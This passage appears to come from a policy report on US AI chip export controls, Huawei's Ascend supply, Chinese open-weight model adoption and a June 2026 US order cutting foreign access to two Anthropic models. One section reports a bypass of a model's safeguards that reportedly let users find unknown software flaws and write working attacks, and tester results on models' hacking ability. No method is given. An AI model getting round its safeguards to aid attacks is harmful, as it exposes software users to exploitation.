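DeepSeek had more success with V4, a model it optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Within a week of its release in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had approached Huawei about new orders, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). Until then, nobody had shown that Ascend chips could serve a leading model to users at scale. But the support Huawei announced was for running V4, which is easier than training it. In September 2026, analysts told the Associated Press that Chinese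 developers still often trained their models on American chips (ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026)).

On 30 September DeepSeek also published software that lets programmers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* ("Huawei's AI chips: not enough to sell"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), explains that Huawei can serve only a limited number of customers if its engineers have to adapt each new customer's code. With public tools, customers can do more of that work themselves. Jensen Huang described this process. A university in Brazil could use the same tools if it could get the chips.

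### China's refusal of the H200

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there, according to McGuire's paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). The decision came close to lifting the American refusal to sell. If that refusal were the only thing keeping Chinese customers from Nvidia, lifting it should have brought them back.

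BIS issued the rule that allowed these sales in mid-January 2026. A day later, the Chinese authorities reportedly told customs officers to block the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Some chips later got through, but Huxiu reports from Nvidia's accounts that they brought in less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, and that Nvidia had not managed to sell all the chips Washington had approved.

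Beijing's motives are disputed. McGuire thought its earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, since China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help. But Washington then approved a much better chip, the H200, and Beijing still kept most of those out. China could again be holding out for something better, but it now seems more likely to be protecting Huawei. Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

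Distrust probably matters too. Jordamøn argues that each American reversal taught Chinese planners that Washington could withdraw access again on a political timetable. This expectation corresponds to a low *q* in the previous section's inequality. The two governments' conditions also conflicted. Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for operations abroad.

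Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI developers use them when they can get them, and smugglers have found plenty of buyers. But the Chinese government, which has a domestic chip industry to protect, is refusing the chips. Most outsiders have no such industry, so their governments would have less reason to turn American chips away if Washington withheld them for a few years and then relented. The H200 episode is therefore weak evidence of whether outsiders would buy American chips again.

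### How much would have happened anyway?

Mishel Kondi, an analyst at the security research organisation C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that it would be a mistake to see China's drive for self-sufficiency as a response to export controls. China announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, seven years before the broad controls. Huawei also had its own AI chips and software before the first Trump administration stopped Taiwan's TSMC from working for it in 2020. TSMC was already making an Ascend chip, the 910A, and Huawei had released CANN in 2018.

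The controls could still have sped up the shift to Chinese suppliers. Chinese equipment makers gained little ground at home from 2014 to 2021 despite heavy state support, and their share then more than doubled. This timing is CSIS's best evidence that the controls accelerated the shift. But state investment takes years to produce results, so some of the rise would have come even without the controls. The latest jump in equipment sales also followed both the third chip fund and the order to telecom operators. CSIS acknowledges that comprehensive data on the pace of the shift don't exist, and its before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy.

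A better test would compare products the controls covered with similar products they didn't. A rough version is possible with older, simpler chips, most of which China could still buy freely. From 2014 to 2025, Chinese capacity to make these chips grew four times faster than world demand, and China now has about half the world's capacity. That much substitution in a mostly open market suggests that China would have replaced some foreign AI chips even without the controls. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some buyers of older chips switched to Chinese ones out of fear that the controls would be extended.

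Huawei's sales figures also overstate how far China has replaced foreign technology. Its leading chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo, and stockpiled Korean memory before controls on it took effect.

The controls therefore seem to have sped up the adoption of Chinese chips more than their production. Many well-funded companies that had preferred Nvidia now want all the chips Huawei can make, a shift that would probably have taken much longer if Nvidia's chips had remained freely available. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chipmaking machines, but they blocked it from buying the best ones.

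### What Huawei can make

Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, on sale since March 2026, has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a query, when a model reads the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant mainly for training. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that systems built from the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of the year, according to *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

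At the low-precision arithmetic now common in AI, the Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second, against 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At somewhat higher precision, it performs about half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But Morgan Stanley found that Ascend 950 cards generated text 50 to 150 per cent faster than Nvidia's H20, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. That advantage matters much more to a Chinese company whose benchmark is the H20 than to an Indian or Brazilian company that can buy from Nvidia's full range.

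At the price Huawei was recently quoting, its 950DT is not cheap enough to make up for being slower than Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computation per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth (the speed at which data reaches the processor) per dollar. Memory shortages have since pushed prices up. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). If the B300 still costs $40,000, it now delivers about six times as much computation per dollar as the 950DT and around twice as much memory bandwidth.

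Huawei also links many chips to compensate for the weakness of each one, and Epoch AI considers it most competitive in this area. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 of its own, and a newer Huawei system is designed for 8,192. The larger systems need more power, more optical cables and very good software to keep data from travelling too far between chips. They also use up thousands of scarce chips at a time.

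Supply is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Most of the second figure depends on foreign memory or on a slower substitute:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
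| 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory made in China |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI admits that its smuggling estimate is speculative. It inferred the volume from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But Huawei's output is far smaller than Nvidia's whether or not the estimate is right. Together, the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 output equals about 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent if every uncertain figure turns out in Huawei's favour.

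The stockpile should run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, because Nvidia's suppliers are expanding too and Nvidia's chips do more with each unit of memory.

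Chipmaking tools are the other constraint. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine circuits in repeated passes with an older kind of lithography, which is slower and ruins more chips. It can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chip. Engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine from parts of older ones, according to CSIS. But Huawei's Yu Chengdong said in September 2026 that China's extreme ultraviolet machines were still in development, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to affect output until after 2030.

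### Is the gap widening to seventeenfold?

According to McGuire, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and the gap would grow to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans using total processing performance, the measure used for the diffusion rule's caps. He also concluded that Huawei could not make up for the gap by producing more chips. Even if it made 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its total computing power would fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

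The 2026 products mostly support him. As he predicted, Huawei's new Ascend 950 scores lower than the 910C it replaces. It rates about 8,000 on this measure, while the 910C rated roughly 12,700, or about 80 per cent of the H200's score. The B300 is now 6.75 times as powerful as the 950. His main estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, 1 million chips, was too low, since Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. The extra chips make little difference to the result because so many of them are the weaker 950.

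The forecast for 2027 looks less secure. Epoch AI also expects a gap of about 17.5 times that year, but this isn't independent confirmation, because it uses the same kind of company plans, and those have changed. In September 2025, Huawei scheduled its next chip, the Ascend 960, for the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Huawei now says that one version, the 960DT, will be ready in the first quarter. It plans for the 960 to be twice as powerful as the 950, which would cut the gap to about nine times. Recent reports suggest that the densest systems using Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip have slipped to 2028.

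Huawei may miss its new date. Systems using the 950DT are only now approaching volume production, and a chip that is "ready" in March may not reach many customers that year. A gap of between nine and seventeen times by late 2027 seems a reasonable reading of both companies' plans. Even a ninefold gap would mean that Huawei is not a close substitute for Nvidia.

### Why so few chips leave China

An outsider, though, only needs Huawei to have enough adequate chips to sell, not to match Nvidia. Ten thousand H100s' worth of computing power would be a large national project for most countries, but it is only about 1 per cent of what Huawei will produce in 2026. Beijing could therefore supply a few friendly governments if it wanted to for political reasons.

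Huawei could not supply many countries. It would need almost 6 per cent of its 2026 output to match the 50,000 GPUs that the diffusion rule would have allowed one middle-tier country. Supplying 18 of the roughly 150 middle-tier countries at that level would use up all of its output.

Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make. The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026 (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). ByteDance has committed $5.6 billion to the 950PR and is also buying from smaller Chinese chipmakers, one of which reportedly gave ByteDance GPUs meant for its own use. Huawei is testing and deploying a cluster of 256,000 chips. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm, expects China to have six or seven leading AI laboratories within two years, each training models that need infrastructure on that scale (Wallstreetcn). Six such clusters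 would take about 1.5 million chips, roughly Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026.

Xu said that Ascend supply fell far short of Chinese demand, so Huawei had no plan for a full expansion abroad. Huawei had run tests with a few countries that badly needed the chips and had supplied them with very small quantities, but he didn't name the countries. His account is more convincing than a rival's estimate would be, because Huawei would normally have good reason to talk up its prospects abroad. The shortage also means that Chinese models, which anyone can download, are much easier to export than Chinese chips.

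The controls caused much of both the demand for Huawei's chips and the shortage of them. The United States sent Chinese companies' orders to Huawei by refusing them Nvidia chips, then kept Huawei from filling those orders by refusing China advanced lithography machines and memory. Capacity made this point about the rush for the Ascend 950 in April 2026. Huawei therefore has a stronger reason to improve its chips, but fewer to spare for buyers outside China.

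This complicates Nvidia's argument that refusing to sell chips to China builds up a competitor. McGuire argues that selling large numbers of H200s to China would free Ascend chips for export, because Chinese companies could use American chips at home. China could then offer subsidised data centres to developing countries, which the shortage has largely prevented. He knew of no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. Both arguments can be right, because American sales would weaken Huawei's hold on its home market over several years but could give it chips to export within months. Beijing has so far prevented this by refusing the H200.

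The shortage may not last. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 if China's memory industry expands as fast as the more optimistic forecasts suggest. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but fourteen to twenty times Huawei's output in 2026. The growth in Huawei's output would matter more to foreign buyers than the gap with Nvidia. Their access to those chips would depend on how fast Chinese demand grew, and McGuire expects it to grow faster than supply.

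### American rules against using Ascend chips

A buyer who finds Ascend chips for sale also has to consider American law. On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the diffusion rule, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon reworded the announcement to warn of the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

The legal argument was the same in both wordings. American rules forbid anyone to buy, use, move or finance an item knowing that someone broke export controls to produce or obtain it. BIS presumed that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were such items, because Huawei had probably needed American technology to design or make them and had no licence for it. The presumption is well founded for the first two, since TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processors for them. BIS at first stated that every user was breaking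 the law, but its revised wording left it free to decide whom to pursue and left buyers to judge the risk. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action in response against anyone who helped to carry out the American measure, so a company with business in both countries could face trouble whether or not it complied with the American rules.

The guidance has not visibly slowed sales in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have all sought Ascend chips since it was issued, and neither Tom's Hardware nor Capacity mentions an American penalty against any of them. Their orders are for the 950, which BIS did not name, although the same reasoning could apply to it. The guidance may matter more outside China. Within days of its release, Malaysia's government announced and then disowned a plan to use Ascend chips. A company that needs Nvidia chips, American cloud services or access to dollars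 could lose a lot by using Ascend chips, even if BIS never brings a case. In the inequality, the guidance raises *P*, the penalty for using the rival supplier, but only for buyers who still depend on the United States for something.

### Sberbank and Latin America

Western sanctions bar Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, from buying advanced chips, and no set of AI obligations would restore its access. In May 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped to run the bank's main AI model, GigaChat, on Chinese processors. Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 the most likely choice.

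Russia's experience suggests that refusal alone does not make a state switch suppliers. Four years of increasingly severe sanctions have made Russia want Chinese chips but have not ensured that it gets them. Sberbank, for example, would have to compete for Huawei's Ascend chips with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Cards using Nvidia chips still made up about 84 per cent of Russian sales of GPU-based AI accelerators in 2025. Traders bring them in through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India and charge a premium. The most popular model is the RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card, which means many buyers are getting nothing close to the best American chips.

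Price also matters. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, thinks Russia's civilian technology companies could not afford to expand with Western chips, which makes Chinese suppliers the cheapest option as well as the easiest politically. He expects Moscow to want a technology bloc with Beijing while resisting complete dependence on it. Russia's war in Ukraine and its closeness to China had already set that course, so although Sberbank shows what a buyer can obtain after being refused, it is a poor guide to how Malaysia or Kenya would choose sides.

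In Latin America, by contrast, Huawei is looking for customers who can also buy from American suppliers. Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud in the region, said in June 2026 that the company was studying whether to use Ascend 950 chips in its data centres there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He gave no timetable and said the chips were at an early stage even in China. Huawei has also bid for work in Egypt.

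Huawei would own the chips in its Latin American data centres and rent out their computing power, so customers could try them without buying hardware or rewriting all their software at once. Huawei has few chips to spare, and renting would let a few thousand serve many small customers. But when Chen spoke, Brazil and Mexico could buy American chips without a cap. If Huawei wins customers there, its prices and existing cloud business are more likely to be the reason than an American refusal to sell chips.

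## Are states turning to Chinese open-weight models because American models can be withheld?

States mostly have not turned to Chinese open-weight models for this reason, at least not yet. Developers around the world had made these models their usual choice by the summer of 2025, almost a year before Washington first cut foreigners off from an American model. They seem to have done so mainly because the best models anyone could download were Chinese. Governments building national AI systems have been slower to adopt them, and most still rely on American technology. But the June 2026 cut-off gave these governments a stronger reason to want models that no foreign government can switch off, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

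### What a state gets when it downloads a model

Huawei's chips are in short supply, but open-weight models can be copied freely once a developer publishes their parameters. A copy made by a ministry in Nairobi does not leave fewer for ByteDance, and neither the developer nor its government can take it back. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) therefore recommends open-weight models to states that fear losing access to American services, though with several warnings.

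An open-weight model protects a state from being cut off only if the copy it uses runs on hardware the state controls. Many people use DeepSeek through its website or app, which the company could close to foreigners as easily as an American developer could close its own. A copy on a rented server is safer, but how safe depends on who owns the server. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value, against 5 per cent for Chinese companies. Its data end in 2024, and it could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. Still, a government could easily end up running a Chinese model in a local data centre whose American operator has to obey the US government.

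Running a model also takes chips, though far fewer than training one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200s. By comparison, SK Telecom in South Korea used between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s for about 73 days to train a model less than a fifth the size of Kimi K3, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Offering Kimi K3 as a service would take more than 20 H200s, because every user's request also needs memory and computing time. But even the diffusion rule would have let a buyer order about 1,700 advanced GPUs without a licence. A government facing chip limits could still run a good model for its own officials, though it might not be able to serve its whole population.

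A government's copy of an open-weight model loses value as newer models appear. The government can fine-tune the copy (train it further on its own data) to suit local languages or laws, but it depends on the developer for the next version.

Free models also affect whether a state has reason to join an agreement. Suppose that an open-weight model is worth *F* to a state whether or not it joins. If the group breaks its promise of access, the state still has *F*, so joining is worth *qA* + (1 − *q*)*F* − *C* and staying out is worth *F*. The state joins if

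*q*(*A* − *F*) > *C*

With the earlier values of *A* = 100, *q* = 0.9 and *C* = 30, the state joins as long as *F* is below about 67. If *q* drops to 0.6, *F* has to be below 50. An offer of American models can therefore recruit states only to the extent that those models are better than the free ones, and that advantage counts for less when states doubt the promise of access.

### The order of 12 June 2026

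In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of companies and agencies so that they could repair their software before hackers had anything similar. In early June it offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then Anthropic had two models of this class, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable had stronger safeguards and was on general sale.

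The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic now legally needed a licence to provide either model to a foreign person. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

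The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports of a more serious bypass that let users find unknown flaws and write working attacks. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder account.

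Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power did not count either. The order showed that Washington could treat a service as an export without writing a new rule.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. All the organisations were American, so the European Union still lacked the access it had just been offered. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the remaining restrictions, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide with tighter safeguards. Anthropic was then still working with the government on which foreign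 partners could have Mythos.

The order denied foreign governments access unconditionally. Commerce published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies, and governments could not have regained access by making promises about export controls or AI safety. Because the order offered no agreement to join, it could not show whether denying access leads states to join one. But it gave every government a reason to lower its estimate of *q*.

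### What governments and companies did next

When G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week, President Emmanuel Macron told them it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of the most advanced models, but called the order "strictly nationalist", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government turned access on and off.

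Macron then asked for the models back, pleading with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and led talks on supplying it through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. As of early July, the G7 had discussed the partner scheme but not agreed on it, according to Chatham House.

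Other European politicians mostly called for European models. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes seven from Britain, France, Finland and Germany, and none suggested using Chinese models. Many looked to Mistral, the French developer, although its models lag behind the best American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

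Europe's largest policy step came before the June order. On 3 June the European Commission proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, with a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade and a plan to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It had not settled how to finance this, and its strong European sovereignty standard would apply to only about a tenth of cloud contracts. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public services off Microsoft's systems. In February, CNAS (2026) had written that many countries were hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access. The order confirmed a fear that was already shaping policy, so even European programmes announced soon after it are hard to attribute to it.

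Chinese models could have replaced only part of what Europe lost. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and British and American government testers published an assessment of its hacking ability a week later. In a test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. But a government that wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own networks had no equal Chinese substitute that July. The loss of two models mattered much less for writing, translation or routine programming.

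### Where people use Chinese models

The available figures disagree widely because they measure different things. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, mainly through Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. It also uses data from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many different models. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) counts visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* estimates DeepSeek's use by country, and some of its estimates appear in an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2026).

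| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | Automated systems download the same small model again and again, while one download can serve a whole company |
| New derivative models, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70 per cent built on Chinese models, 4 per cent on European | Counts adaptations that developers publish, however little anyone uses them |
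| Text processed through OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 72.7 per cent by Chinese models | Covers only the ten most used open models, and no closed ones |
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 (Wang and Siler-Evans) | About 93 per cent to American services | Misses phone apps, developers' connections and local copies |
| DeepSeek's share by country, 2025 (Microsoft) | China 89 per cent, Belarus 56, Cuba 49 | Covers one Chinese developer, whose chatbot is the default on some Chinese phones |

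Newer download figures are larger but no easier to interpret. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion across all platforms. But models with fewer than a billion parameters, small enough for a phone, account for 83 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, according to theCUBE Research. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, where a government worried about losing Mythos would look for a replacement, account for about 1 per cent.

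The Chinese share of downloads also depends on which models are counted. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 per cent for the past year. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder found 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American 15.8 per cent. About half of all Hugging Face downloads are of models made by individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, so excluding them makes the Chinese share much larger.

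Both sets of results can be true because developers who want a model to download and modify now usually start with a Chinese one, while most people who want a chatbot visit an American website. The first three measures classify models by where their developers are based, so they can't show whether Brazil or Malaysia has moved toward China.

The country figures best support the idea that denial drives people to Chinese models. DeepSeek had its largest shares in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to obtain. Its share stayed low in North America and Europe, where people could choose freely. Microsoft also found its use growing across Africa, with help from Huawei. But Belarus and Cuba have long-standing quarrels with Washington and would probably favour Chinese products anyway. They also have few AI users, so even a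 56 per cent share there represents a small number of people.

Wang and Siler-Evans found a wider but less lasting effect. In the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese services' share of worldwide visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent. Their share passed 20 per cent in 11 countries, mostly developing countries or close partners of China. By August their worldwide share had fallen back to about 7 per cent. American services had not become less available, so many users apparently tried DeepSeek out of curiosity and went back.

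None of these measures can show the effect of the June order. Chinese open models had already passed American ones in total downloads by the end of July 2025, and the country figures end in 2025. Measuring the order's effect would require figures by country for the second half of 2026 that separate users who lost access to Fable from those who had never used it.

### Price, language, hosting and the missing American models

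When Wang and Siler-Evans compared prices in July 2025, Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. The researchers doubted that price explained much of the pattern they saw in website visits, since most people use free versions. That reasoning doesn't apply to companies that pay for every request, which mostly connect their software to a model directly and so don't show up in website visits. Price probably explains much of the Chinese lead on OpenRouter, where developers can compare costs and switch easily.

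Language support explains less. American models used to support more languages, but Chinese developers have largely closed the gap. That removed a reason to avoid Chinese models without giving most users a reason to prefer them. Wang and Siler-Evans also tested diplomacy as an explanation, since China announces AI cooperation with more countries, and earlier, than the United States does. They doubted that embassies influence ordinary users, but thought diplomatic contacts might matter for deals between governments.

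Some users would need open-weight models even if the US government had promised never to cut off access, because they need a model they can run themselves. A hospital or tax office, for example, may not be allowed to send its records to a foreign company. The leading American models, including Claude, Gemini and the main GPT series, are available only as services, so these users need an open-weight model, and the strongest ones have lately been Chinese.

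The scarcity of strong American open models best fits the timing of the shift to Chinese ones. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, and Chinese open models took the lead in downloads about seven months later. Meta's Llama models, once the standard choice, fell from 37.4 per cent of the text in OpenRouter's data in January 2025 to zero a year later. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Meta kept its more recent Muse Spark closed at launch because, in the words of its AI chief, it was "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta made that decision itself, without a government order.

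Developers also took up American open models when good ones appeared. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. If developers had been avoiding American models for fear that Washington would withhold them, the two American models should have done badly.

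The fear that American models can be withheld is a better reason to choose open-weight models than to choose Chinese ones. Once a server in Jakarta holds a copy of GPT-OSS or Qwen, neither Washington nor Beijing can recall it. Either government could still stop its companies from publishing the next version. Even the diffusion rule, the broadest set of American controls, exempted open-weight models.

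A new American open-weight model as good and as cheap as the best Chinese ones would help show why some countries now favour Qwen. If it did well in those countries, a lack of good American models would look like the main reason. If they ignored it, distrust of the United States would look more important.

### What governments build on

Governments choose differently from developers, and when their AI projects have a foreign partner, it is usually American. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China that put substantial public money into domestic computing power, models or data. When CNAS published the index in April 2026, about 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one. In an August update covering 184 projects in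 67 countries, the share with a disclosed foreign partner had fallen to 63 per cent, but four-fifths of those still involved an American company. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45 per cent of all infrastructure projects.

Where the base model is known, it is also usually American. Only 25 of about 63 model projects disclose which existing model they build on, and 14 of these use Llama. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Chinese models appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

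American chip rules might have influenced some of these six. Egypt, Kazakhstan and the Emirates have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, while Singapore, Thailand and Uganda have not, but an even split among six countries proves little. All six could have downloaded Llama for free, so none of them turned to a Chinese model because no American one was available.

The Emirates used a Chinese model without leaving their arrangement with Washington. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released a reasoning model built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project that depends on American chips, had been announced a few months earlier.

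Fear of dependence has more clearly led states to build their own models. CNAS finds that more governments are training models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign ones. The number of such projects has roughly doubled every year, and they now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects. Roughly half of the new projects in early 2026 disclosed no foreign partner. The models trained from scratch all lag far behind the best models, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, but some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

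So far governments have mostly tried to do more at home, usually with American chips. If fear of American control were sending them to China, Chinese partners should instead be replacing American ones in the index. A national data centre of Nvidia processors protects a government against an order like the one of June 2026, but the government still needs Washington's permission to buy the next generation.

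The index has limits as a test. It counts a small project in Papua New Guinea the same as a very large one in the Emirates, and a project that names no foreign partner may still have one. It also leaves out everyday use, such as an official drafting letters with DeepSeek. Its data end in June 2026, too early to show a response to the order.

National projects also reflect older choices. Llama was the leading open model when many of them began, and a government that has spent two years adapting one model won't replace it each time a better one appears. Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index, wrote in Consensus Drift that governments added about one Qwen-based project in every quarter of 2025, after only one in all the years before. He calculated that at that pace, Chinese models could make up about one in four new national models by the end of 2027. Most of the 2025 Qwen-based projects were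 in countries that are close American partners, which suggests that quality mattered more to those governments than political alignment.

### Could Beijing withhold its models too?

Governments that rely on Chinese models in case Washington withholds American ones are counting on Chinese developers to keep publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Peterson Institute for International Economics' *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (2026), warn that Beijing might restrict future models, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Washington acted in June because it feared what hackers could do with Fable. As Chinese models improve at the same tasks, Beijing will have the same reason to keep them from foreigners.

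Chinese companies might stop publishing their model weights first, for commercial reasons. Publishing gives away a model that was expensive to train, and Chavez sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed, as Meta has. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models, so a change of policy there would matter more to outsiders than one at any other Chinese developer.

Washington could also restrict access to Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering such limits, an association of smaller technology companies wrote to American officials to defend access to open models already available worldwide. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a statement in favour of open weights. The leading developers of closed models did not sign it. An American ban could remove Chinese models from Hugging Face and from American cloud services,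 through which many foreigners obtain or run them, but it would not delete copies in other countries.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the models they depend on and the hardware to run them. A government that did so would lose only later versions if the United States or China cut off supply. Replacing an old model would also get cheaper each year. By their figures, matching a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost less than ten million in 2026. A ministry that depends on DeepSeek's website lacks this protection, and Beijing could cut it off as quickly as Washington cut off Fable's users.

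## How have the Gulf states responded to limits on chips?

The United Arab Emirates gave up Chinese partners to get American AI chips. Saudi Arabia got American chips too, but kept much more of its Chinese technology. Neither appears to have bought Chinese AI chips in any quantity.

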